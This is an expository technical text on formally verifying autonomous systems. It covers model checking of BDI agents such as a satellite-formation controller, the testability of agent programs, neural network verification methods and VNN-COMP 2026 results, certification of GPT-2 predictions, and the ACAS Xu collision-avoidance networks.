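The researchers wrote the rescue robot example for the paper as an illustration. Their second example is more persuasive because its code came from a satellite-control project whose developers had not planned to verify it. Each satellite must take up a position in a formation in low Earth orbit. It has three thrusters, each with two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks.

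A separate program, the abstraction engine, turns raw measurements into beliefs, so the agent never handles the measurements themselves. For example, if the fuel pressure at a thruster's output drops below 1, the agent receives the belief that this thruster is broken. To list the possible perceptions, the researchers searched the abstraction engine's code for every place where it adds or removes a belief.

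The developers had already tested the system in simulation, where a program called a "gremlin" introduced hardware failures at chosen moments, and in a laboratory, where people pushed model satellites off course. Model checking still revealed missing plans, all for situations in which information changes quickly. In one, the agent has already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learns that another thruster has broken. In another, the agent has repaired a thruster and then learns that it is broken again. The final program has a plan for both of these situations. When the repair fails, the agent now deletes its belief that the thruster is fixed and abandons the manoeuvre.

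Like the fault in the small stopping network, these faults occur in only a small fraction of the possible cases. The gremlin could have produced either situation, but only if somebody had thought of the right failures in the right order, whereas AJPF tries every order.

The table gives some of the results, from a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. The second column gives the number of perceptions or messages that might or might not arrive each time the agent acted.

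| What the agent eventually believes | Inputs that may or may not arrive | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is holding its position; no thruster can fail | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| It is holding its position or has a broken thruster; all three can fail | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| It is holding its position; one thruster can fail but is repairable | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| (Leader) Four satellites have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
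| (Leader) Four satellites have moved from a square to a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All of these results depend on stated assumptions. The first assumes the agent gets a route whenever it asks for one, and that following the route leads it to believe it has arrived. Without this assumption, the model checker would find a run in which the route never comes and the agent waits forever. Real satellites sometimes fail to reach their destination, and Dennis and colleagues suggest combining such proofs with estimates of how often each assumption holds.

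### What makes the agent checkable

Verification succeeds in large part because engineers can write properties using terms from the satellite's program, such as "broken thruster" and "holding position". The weights of the small stopping network have no such meanings. Engineers could still verify the network because its property mentioned only inputs and output, but they couldn't write a property about its reasons. Properties of an agent can refer to its beliefs, and Dennis and colleagues proved that a cruise-control agent never accelerates unless it believes that doing so is safe. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which still recommends BDI agents and AJPF, notes that engineers could also translate such properties into everyday language, so that people without mathematical training can check them against the requirements.

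The inputs are also few and discrete. The satellite agent is told whether a thruster is broken, not what its pressure is, so the model checker has to try only two cases instead of a continuous range. The agent also receives the name of each route it requests, and there could be any number of names. The researchers found that a single placeholder could represent them all, because the program passes each name on without examining it.

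A failed check produces a counterexample, which is a readable sequence of events and beliefs. From the sequence "thruster fixed, thruster broken again", for example, an engineer can see that no plan covers that case. Since each plan contains its own guard, the engineer can usually add the missing plan without rewriting the others. The engineer should then repeat all the proofs, because a new plan can change beliefs that other guards depend on.

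Any program with readable states and a short list of discrete inputs, including a learned decision tree, would share most of these advantages, even if it were not written in a BDI language. A BDI agent with hundreds of inputs would lose some of them.

### How quickly the states multiply

If each input may or may not arrive, two inputs have four possible combinations and eight have 256. The agent can meet a different combination after each action, so the number of states can grow very quickly. This is called state explosion. When Dennis and colleagues let all three thrusters fail, the number of states rose from 33 to 16,609 and the verification time from 10 seconds to about 79 minutes.

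The size of the search depends on the property being proved as well as on the inputs. The researchers wanted to prove that the satellite reaches its position even if any of its thrusters breaks, as long as the breaks are repairable. This requires extra assumptions about each thruster, which lengthen the property and enlarge the search. They succeeded for one thruster, but could not construct the search for all three in a reasonable time. They also left thruster failures out of the study of several satellites, so the published proofs do not cover a formation in which one satellite breaks down, a case that would matter to an operator.

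AJPF is also slow, exploring between about one and seven states a second in the runs in the table. If the inspection robot's agent remembers whether it has visited each of 20 rooms, there are about a million combinations, which would take more than three days to explore at the speed of the three-thruster run. A current computer would be faster, but each extra room doubles the number of combinations, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more rooms in the same time.

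Designers can reduce the number of states by giving the agent less to remember. If a separate program kept the list of rooms and told the agent only whether any remained, 20 yes-or-no beliefs would become one, though someone would have to check the separate program. Designers can also verify each agent alone. For the rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues proved that the searcher sends a message when it finds someone and that the lifter frees the person when it receives one. Together with the assumption that messages arrive, these results imply that the lifter frees anyone the searcher finds, so the model checker never has to explore the two robots together.

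A third option is to translate the agent for a different model checker. Dennis and colleagues say that checking real code is typically much slower than checking a model of it. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reviews several translations, including an early one that converted AgentSpeak programs for the model checker SPIN and an automated one for single agents written in GOAL. However, the proof then applies to the translation, so an error in the translator could invalidate it.

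Translation can also let engineers ask new kinds of question about an agent. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates agent programs for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and proposes that the agent use the same model during operation to compare the likely consequences of its options. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) presents a logic that covers time, belief, preference and intention. It proves that the logic's rules of inference are complete, meaning that they can derive every valid statement in the logic, and provides a model-checking algorithm. Engineers could use this logic to check more kinds of property, but it does not reduce the number of states.

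### Correct choices from false beliefs

Like a verified rule base, a verified agent can reason correctly from a false report. Dennis and colleagues state that their guarantees are about the system's decisions, "not about its external effects".

A guarantee of this kind is still useful. Many autonomous systems replace a human operator, and the proof can help an assessor judge whether the agent would make the same decisions as a competent operator with the same information. It also helps engineers decide what to check next, because each assumption that links a belief to a fact becomes a requirement for a sensor, a motor or a radio link. They can support some of these requirements with tests and monitor others while the robot is running.

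Trying every combination of perceptions also gives some protection against bad sensors. In the cruise-control study, AJPF checked cases in which the driver appears to brake and accelerate at the same time, which the researchers point out a faulty sensor could report. The agent will then choose consistently with its beliefs, although its choice may still be wrong for the actual road conditions. Their analysis of messages was narrower. It included only the messages that the known satellites send, and left out corrupted messages and unknown senders.

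A proof can miss errors in the rules. The rescue robot believes that the area is empty when its map contains no square that it does not believe to be empty. If someone forgets to load the map, there are no squares, so the condition is true immediately and the robot can leave without searching. It still satisfies the property about leaving, because it believes that the area is empty. Many readers would approve this short, readable rule, and AJPF would reveal the problem only if somebody ran it with an empty map or wrote a property that mentions the real number of squares.

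The abstraction engine can also contain errors. If a healthy thruster sometimes has an output pressure of 0.9, the threshold of 1 will lead the agent to believe that the thruster is broken. The threshold is explicit and easy to change, but the model checking did not cover it, because the researchers examined the abstraction engine only to identify which beliefs it could produce.

### Trillions of paths

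Winikoff and Cranefield calculated how many ways a BDI program can run and concluded that testing a whole agent is not feasible.

Their smallest example is a goal with two plans, one consisting of action $a$ and the other of action $b$. The agent can succeed in four ways: $a$ works, $b$ works, $a$ fails and then $b$ works, or $b$ fails and then $a$ works. It can fail in two ways, since both actions can fail in either order. This two-action program therefore has six paths.

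Larger programs consist of layers. Suppose that every goal has two plans, and that every plan above the bottom layer has two sub-goals, with one action before, between and after them. Let $s$ and $f$ be the numbers of ways in which a plan can succeed and fail. The agent can start with either plan, and it can succeed at once or after the other plan has failed, so the numbers of successes $S$ and failures $F$ for a goal are:

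$$S = 2s(1 + f), \qquad F = 2f^2$$

A plan in the next layer up succeeds only if both of its sub-goals do. It can fail at any of its three actions or at either sub-goal. Adding up these cases gives:

$$s' = S^2, \qquad f' = 1 + (F + S)(1 + S)$$

A bottom plan with one action has $s = f = 1$, which gives the six paths above. A second layer brings the total to 2,946, and a third brings it to about 25 trillion, in a program with only 62 actions. Testing every path would take almost 800 years at a thousand tests a second.

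Most of the growth comes from the agent trying another plan after a failure. Without this feature, the three-layer program could succeed in only 128 ways, instead of more than 6 trillion. But the feature is also a major reason to use BDI agents, because it makes them much more reliable. In a somewhat larger example, in which each action has a 5 percent chance of failing, the agent fails to achieve its main goal 72 percent of the time without the feature and less than 1 percent of the time with it. The low failure rate also makes testing harder, because the many paths that end in failure hardly ever occur.

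These example programs are unrealistically regular, so Winikoff and Cranefield also examined a business application at the car manufacturer Daimler. It had 57 goals and, by their estimate, at least 1.6 trillion paths. Its developers had reported that getting the plans' guards right for every scenario was a big challenge during testing. This suggests that readable plans are not always easy to repair. Each guard may be clear on its own, but the guards together determine which plan runs, and there are too many combinations for anyone to read.

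### Whether hard to test means hard to verify

Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with a weaker standard than covering every path. The tests only have to take each branch of the program at least once, so the three-layer program needs 141 tests instead of 25 trillion, which is practical. However, Winikoff describes this standard as a minimum. An agent's behaviour depends on its history, so a plan that works when it runs first may not work after two others have failed, and taking each branch once would not reveal that.

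Both studies also compared agents with procedural programs. A procedural program with 62 statements has at most 7 billion paths, while the agent has 25 trillion. The gap is small under the weaker standard, where a procedural program with a realistic amount of error handling needs up to 122 tests and the agent needs 141. For larger programs, the agent needed more tests in two of three cases. An engineer who could do the job with a procedural program therefore has a reason to prefer it to a BDI agent, even though both are symbolic.

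Path counts cannot settle the comparison with neural networks. Winikoff and Cranefield acknowledge that their measure ignores the values of variables, so a program that only squares a number has one path, whatever the number. The code that runs a neural network performs much the same arithmetic in the same order for every input, so by this measure it could have a single path and need only one test, which is plainly not enough. The count also depends on what is treated as a branch. If each hidden unit's switch between zero and a positive value counts as one, the same network can have an astronomical number of paths.

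When several paths lead to the same state, a model checker also explores what follows only once. Engineers who verify a sub-goal for every situation in which it could arise can reuse the result elsewhere in the program. Winikoff and Cranefield themselves regard model checking as promising for these reasons, and in the satellite study it found faults that tests had missed. The difficulty of testing agents is therefore a reason to prove things about them, where proof is practical. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that it was practical only for quite small systems. The satellite's reasoning program is such a system, with a published listing of less than a hundred lines.

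Agents that are too large to model check still need testing. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) maps the agents' reasoning onto a simulation that advances from one event to the next. The simulation can try many sequences of events without waiting for real robots to move, but it covers only a sample of the possible runs.

Learned components can make a BDI agent even harder to verify. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* surveys ways of adding them. If a network chose which of several suitable plans to run, nobody could predict the agent's choice by reading the plans. A model checker could treat that choice as one more input and try every plan whose guard is true. Any property it proved would hold whatever the network chose, but the search would be larger. Some useful properties might also fail because they depend on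 the network choosing well.

It makes sense to keep the inspection robot's agent small. It needs four yes-or-no inputs: whether the battery is low, whether a room remains to be inspected, whether an operator has sent a request and whether the robot has arrived. These have 16 combinations, as many as in the satellite run that took about seven minutes. A useful property to verify would be that the agent never sets off for another room while it believes that the battery is low. The engineers would still have to decide how much charge counts as low and measure how much a trip through the plant uses.

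## Verifying a neural network against a written property

A small BDI agent has so few yes-or-no inputs that AJPF can try every combination. A neural network usually takes numbers that vary continuously, such as a distance in metres, so no tool can try every input. Neural network verifiers instead calculate what outputs the network can produce for a whole range of inputs at once.

The problem fits in one line. Let $f$ be the function that the network computes, $X$ the set of inputs that the property covers and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that

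$$\text{for all } x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

or to find a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. For the small stopping network, $X$ contains every situation in which the robot should stop, and $Y$ contains every score above zero.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a range of methods, from cheap and loose to expensive and exact. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how they work. Both inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit applies the function ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which replaces negative numbers with zero:

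$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 2.5.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could take. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows both units to output 2 at once, which is impossible because one output requires $x_2 = 1$ and the other requires $x_2 = -1$.

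Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. It replaces the bent ReLU function with a straight line that is never below it. For an input $z$ between −2 and 2, the tightest such line runs from 0 at the left end to 2 at the right end:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$$

Applying this to both units gives

$$y \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

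The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. That is still too high.

Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether a unit is active (its input is positive) or inactive. The verifier might start with the first unit. If that unit is inactive, it outputs 0 and the other unit outputs at most 2, so $y$ is at most 2 and the property holds in this case. If the first unit is active, the linear bound can still reach 3, so the verifier splits again on the second unit. With both units active, $y = 2x_1$. With only the first active, $y = x_1 + x_2$. Neither can exceed 2, so the property holds in every case.

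Interval bounds and linear relaxation are incomplete because they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. Branch and bound is complete because it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. If the arithmetic is exact, all three are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved.

Interval bounds get much looser in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals in part of the calculation. This changed the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by almost 800 in one with six layers.

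### Why the cases multiply

A hidden unit is undecided if its bounds allow it to be either active or inactive. With $n$ undecided units, there are up to $2^n$ cases to consider. In the stopping network, the input to the first unit ranges from 0.5 to 3.35 over all the situations the property covers, so this unit is always active. The input to the second ranges from −1.6 to 1.4, so it is undecided, and the algebra for this network therefore had only two cases. A network with 300 undecided units could have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

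Verifiers usually have to examine far fewer cases than that. Good bounds show that many units are always active or always inactive, and let the verifier finish some branches early. In the two-unit example, the verifier never had to separately consider the case where both units are inactive.

A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units. If it halves the range of each of five inputs, it gets 32 smaller problems, each with tighter bounds. This works well for controllers that take only a few measurements. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce $2^{3072}$ problems.

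### Local robustness

Since nobody can define "a person is present" in terms of pixels, researchers usually start from one photograph $x_0$ whose correct class $c$ they already know, and require the network to give the same answer for every image close to it:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } |x_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i:\quad \text{class}(x) = c$$

This property is called local robustness. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel's brightness may change. It is often as small as 1/255 of the full range, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

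Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. A proof of local robustness rules out this fault, but only for images within $\varepsilon$ of one photograph. If the robot's camera sees the same person from a step further to the left, most pixels will change by far more than $\varepsilon$, and the proof no longer applies.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems closer to the robot's situation. A network has to recognise an object indoors while the camera moves slightly. The best verifiers settled 99 of these 100 problems, proving the property in 93 and finding counterexamples in 6. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which the inspection robot covers at full speed in less than 7 microseconds.

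Another set of problems concerns object detection, which the robot would need to find people. The property is that at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the object after any small change to the image. The winning verifier proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The proofs start from images in which the network has already found the object, so they don't cover people it misses.

Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One network in the competition classifies small photographs into ten categories. When its developer trained it to tolerate changes of 2/255, it classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. For changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

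### Harder than it looks, but decidable

A ReLU network has a finite number of units and therefore a finite number of cases, so branch and bound must eventually finish. The verification problem is therefore decidable, though solving it may take far too long. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that Katz and colleagues showed the problem to be NP-complete in 2017, when they introduced the verifier Reluplex. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is this hard even with a single hidden layer. The problem is at least as hard for networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, but researchers have not settled exactly how hard.

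The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the statement "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The hidden unit

$$\text{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

outputs 1 when the statement is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit for each statement, and a few more to rule out values between 0 and 1, asking whether the network can produce a certain output is the same as asking whether all the statements can be true together. That question is a standard NP-complete problem. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all of them. So the worst case does not arise every time, even in problems that encode logic puzzles.

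Verifying computer programs in general is even harder. Programs can contain loops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Verification of programs in general is therefore undecidable, however much time is available. Undecidability also affects symbolic agents. Kouvaros (2023) notes in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that verification is undecidable in general for systems with an arbitrary number of agents, such as robot swarms. For some kinds of system, researchers can calculate a "cutoff", a number of agents beyond which adding more doesn't affect whether the property holds, and then check only the systems up to that size.

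A network also becomes harder to verify when it runs in a loop, as a controller does, because each action it chooses changes the world and therefore its next inputs. Kouvaros and colleagues studied agents that perceive through a neural network and choose actions by symbolic rules. They showed that even the question of whether such a system can ever reach a given state is undecidable, and they made it decidable by limiting the number of steps.

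Decidability therefore can't explain why symbolic agents are easier to verify. If anything, it favours a single pass through a network over a program. Kouvaros points to a more practical difference, the time it takes to check whether a basic statement is true in a given state. In a symbolic system, this time is small and fixed because the model checker only looks up, for example, whether the satellite agent believes that a thruster is broken. For an agent with a neural network, the same step can require working out every output the network could produce from a range of inputs, which is an NP-complete problem.

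The designer also has more control over how hard a symbolic agent is to verify. The agent's possible states multiply as beliefs are added, much as the cases to check in a network multiply with its undecided units, but the designer chooses the beliefs. Training determines what a network's hidden units respond to, and removing half of them would change how the network behaves. Engineers can also write properties about an agent's beliefs, as they did for the satellite.

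These advantages depend on the agent being small. AJPF took more than an hour to check one property of the satellite agent. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems about a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with about 13,000 parameters, within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The comparison is rough because the satellite study used an old laptop and covered sequences of decisions, while the aircraft properties concern one decision at a time. Still, a small network with a clear numerical property can be easier to verify than a symbolic agent with many inputs.

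### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers from different teams on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026, compared with seven ranked the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track had 24 benchmarks (sets of related problems) with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often around 100 seconds.

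The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and a deliberately simple one, SuperSimple.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

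α,β-CROWN, which has won every year since 2021, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, without any branching. It found most of the counterexamples, but only about a quarter as many proofs as the winner. Some of this difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Still, it suggests that branching matters much more for proving properties than for refuting them.

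The winner's 94 percent includes 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, all of which it solved. Without them its share would be 91 percent, so these easy problems don't account for the high score. A more important limitation is how the organisers and participants chose the problems. A benchmark entered the main track if at least half the participants voted for it. Some proposers removed problems that were too easy, and others shrank their networks to suit the tools. The percentages are useful for comparing verifiers, but a designer can't treat them as the chance that a verifier will succeed on the robot's network.

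An AI coding agent wrote most of vibecheck, the second-place tool. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It gave no wrong answers and solved 3,108 problems, more than twice as many as nnenum, an older Stony Brook verifier that ran without a graphics processor. AI agents can evidently now write competitive verification tools, as well as the programs and proofs that such tools check.

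### Why the number of parameters misleads

For verification, how many inputs can vary and how far they can vary matter at least as much as the network's number of parameters. The next table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial networks with a lattice structure | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
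| Image generators combined with a distance estimator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photograph classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

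The winner solved every problem about the lattice networks, the largest of which has 67 million parameters, but only 62 percent of those about vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. All 36 traffic sign results are counterexamples, and no tool proved any of these classifiers robust, even around the images the proposers selected.

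The number of inputs can also be misleading. VGG16 takes 150,528 inputs, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves a very small set of images to consider. An assessor who reads that a network with 138 million parameters has been verified should ask which inputs the proof covers.

A very small network can also be hard to verify if the property covers a wide range of behaviour. In one benchmark, tools must determine whether a controller for a simulated drone is stable. The organisers list the network as having 275 parameters and six inputs. The two leading tools solved all 80 problems, but PyRAT, in third place, solved only eight.

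The number of parameters affects how much memory a verifier needs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units take up about 4 gigabytes, before the verifier stores any of its own calculations. They split the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks without changing the bounds. This allows larger networks to fit in memory but doesn't reduce the number of cases the verifier must check.

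### Wrong answers

A false proof is the most dangerous error a verifier can make, because engineers may then stop looking for a fault. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect, but most of the incorrect results were not false proofs. Agate produced 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had the next highest number, with 94.

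The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers check it by running the network on that input. A correct answer earns 10 points and a false proof loses 150, but the penalty applies only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so some false proofs could go unnoticed.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. But the proposers had removed nearly all the problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "the property holds" would also have scored 100 percent. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it is better at verifying transformers.

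The tool SobolBox reports that a property holds when extensive sampling finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition counts them as solved unless another tool refutes them, but an assessor who needs a proof should not accept them.

Benchmarks with known answers provide a better check. For one of them, the proposers built networks with counterexamples that ordinary searches have trouble finding. The winner's only incorrect result came from this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on it. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean checks proofs about ordinary programs. An assessor would then not need to trust the verifier.

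### Rounding errors

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong because of rounding. Most verification methods assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. If a verifier rounds an upper bound down, the bound may be slightly lower than the true maximum, and the verifier may accept a false property. The network also rounds when it runs, so two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different outputs.

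In the worked example, $y$ never exceeds 2 in exact arithmetic. If the property were $y \le 2$ instead of $y \le 2.5$, a rounding error in the last digit could make it fail on a real computer, despite a valid mathematical proof.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct, because one tool might prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers recalculate the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If it violates the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found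 it gets full points, but the tools that reported a proof keep theirs.

This is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but it does not determine which answer is right in a borderline case. The organisers acknowledge that their reference program also rounds. Among the leading tools, PyRAT is designed to account for rounding errors, but only when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. For a stopping network, they could require the score to be above 0.01 instead of above zero, as long as they have shown that rounding can't change it by that much. They should also verify the exact version they will install. Reducing the precision of the weights to fit a smaller chip produces a different network, which needs its own proof.

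### Transformers and language models

Today's large language models are transformers, a type of network whose attention layers compute how strongly each part of the input should influence the others. These layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. Straight-line bounds fit products of two varying quantities poorly, so the looseness builds up faster than it does with ordinary layers.

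The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are tiny, with two or three layers, and their proposers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Even for these networks, the winning verifier proved robustness to a one-step change in brightness in only 123 of 200 cases.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a much larger network, the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. The researchers let every number in the prompt's representation change by up to 0.002 and asked whether the model would still predict the same next token. When they compared that token only with the other most likely candidates, 20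 in all, their method certified the prediction for 45 of 50 prompts. When they included the model's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it certified the prediction for 20 of the 50.

These certificates cover no other prompt that a user could type, because a change of 0.002 is at most 7 percent of what it would take to turn one token into its nearest neighbour. The researchers call their results sound, but the calculation for the whole model relies on an error estimate that they took from random samples and doubled for safety. A strict proof would need a guaranteed limit on that error. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases across GPT-2 and a smaller model and found none, which is encouraging but is a form of testing.

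The computation required also rises quickly. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the researchers checked only whether one early layer kept giving the most attention to the same token. Verification took about 45 minutes per prompt and succeeded for 41 percent of prompts, although attacks suggested that the property could hold for as many as 91 percent.

Verifying a network against real changes of wording is harder still. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) considered prompts in which synonyms replace some of the words. They write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they analysed GPT-2 one layer at a time. They found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases. A perfect verifier would return a counterexample for those prompts, but it is unclear whether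 each counterexample would be a fault, since a different word can justify a different continuation.

A property that covers all prompts, rather than just those close to a given one, is hard to verify because there are so many possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A verifier that uses the model's internal structure could avoid this, but only if the set of prompts has a structure it can exploit, such as a formal grammar.

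Deployed language models are often thousands of times larger than the GPT-2 model in these experiments, and they accept prompts of many thousands of tokens. Faster computers alone will not make them verifiable, partly because nobody has a written property for most of what people want from these models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) names both scale and the lack of specifications as severe obstacles. It recommends that engineers who put such a model in a vehicle or robot concentrate proofs on the surrounding components whose correct behaviour they can specify.

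## Aircraft collision avoidance as a table and as a neural network

VNN-COMP 2026 includes aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers trained to replace a large table of numbers. Engineers have tried to verify this kind of function both as a table and as a network, so the two can be compared.

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing it after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, and later started work on a successor, ACAS X. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes the aim as preventing near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The version for large crewed aircraft gives only vertical advice, such as "do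 not climb". ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. The aircraft carrying the system is called the "ownship" and the other is the "intruder".

### How engineers compute the advice

Engineers work out the advice before any flight, using a Markov decision process. This is a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and each event has a value. A near-collision has a large negative value. An alert has a small one, because pilots won't accept a system that interrupts them too often. The score of action $a$ in state $s$ is its immediate value $R$ plus the average score of the best action in whatever state comes next:

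$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

A program calculates these scores for a grid of states and stores them. In flight, the system looks up the current state and picks the action with the highest score.

Suppose a near-collision counts as −1 and an alert as −0.01. If the risk is 3 percent without a turn and 1 percent with one, the scores are −0.03 and −0.02, so the system advises the turn. If the risk is 0.5 percent without a turn and 0.1 percent with one, the scores are −0.005 and −0.011, so the table is designed to give no alert even though a turn would be safer.

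For verification, the table resembles a very long list of symbolic rules, although nobody wrote its entries as rules. Each entry refers to one situation that an engineer can describe, and a program can check the entries one at a time.

### Why 45 networks replaced the table

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the ACAS Xu table for turns. A state consists of seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means no action is necessary.

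The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing states in regions where the scores changed smoothly. The smaller table still had 120 million states and 600 million scores, and took up more than 2 gigabytes. An ordinary computer can store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. The designers therefore wanted a version that would run on existing hardware, and they judged that anything under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

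Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, which would have been easier to check than a neural network. However, even trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different best advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in about 2 percent of states.

A network trained to match the table's scores closely can still choose a different advisory, because the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small error can reverse their order. The researchers therefore gave extra weight in training to errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. Agreement with the table's turn advisories rose from 72–74 percent to 90–94 percent.

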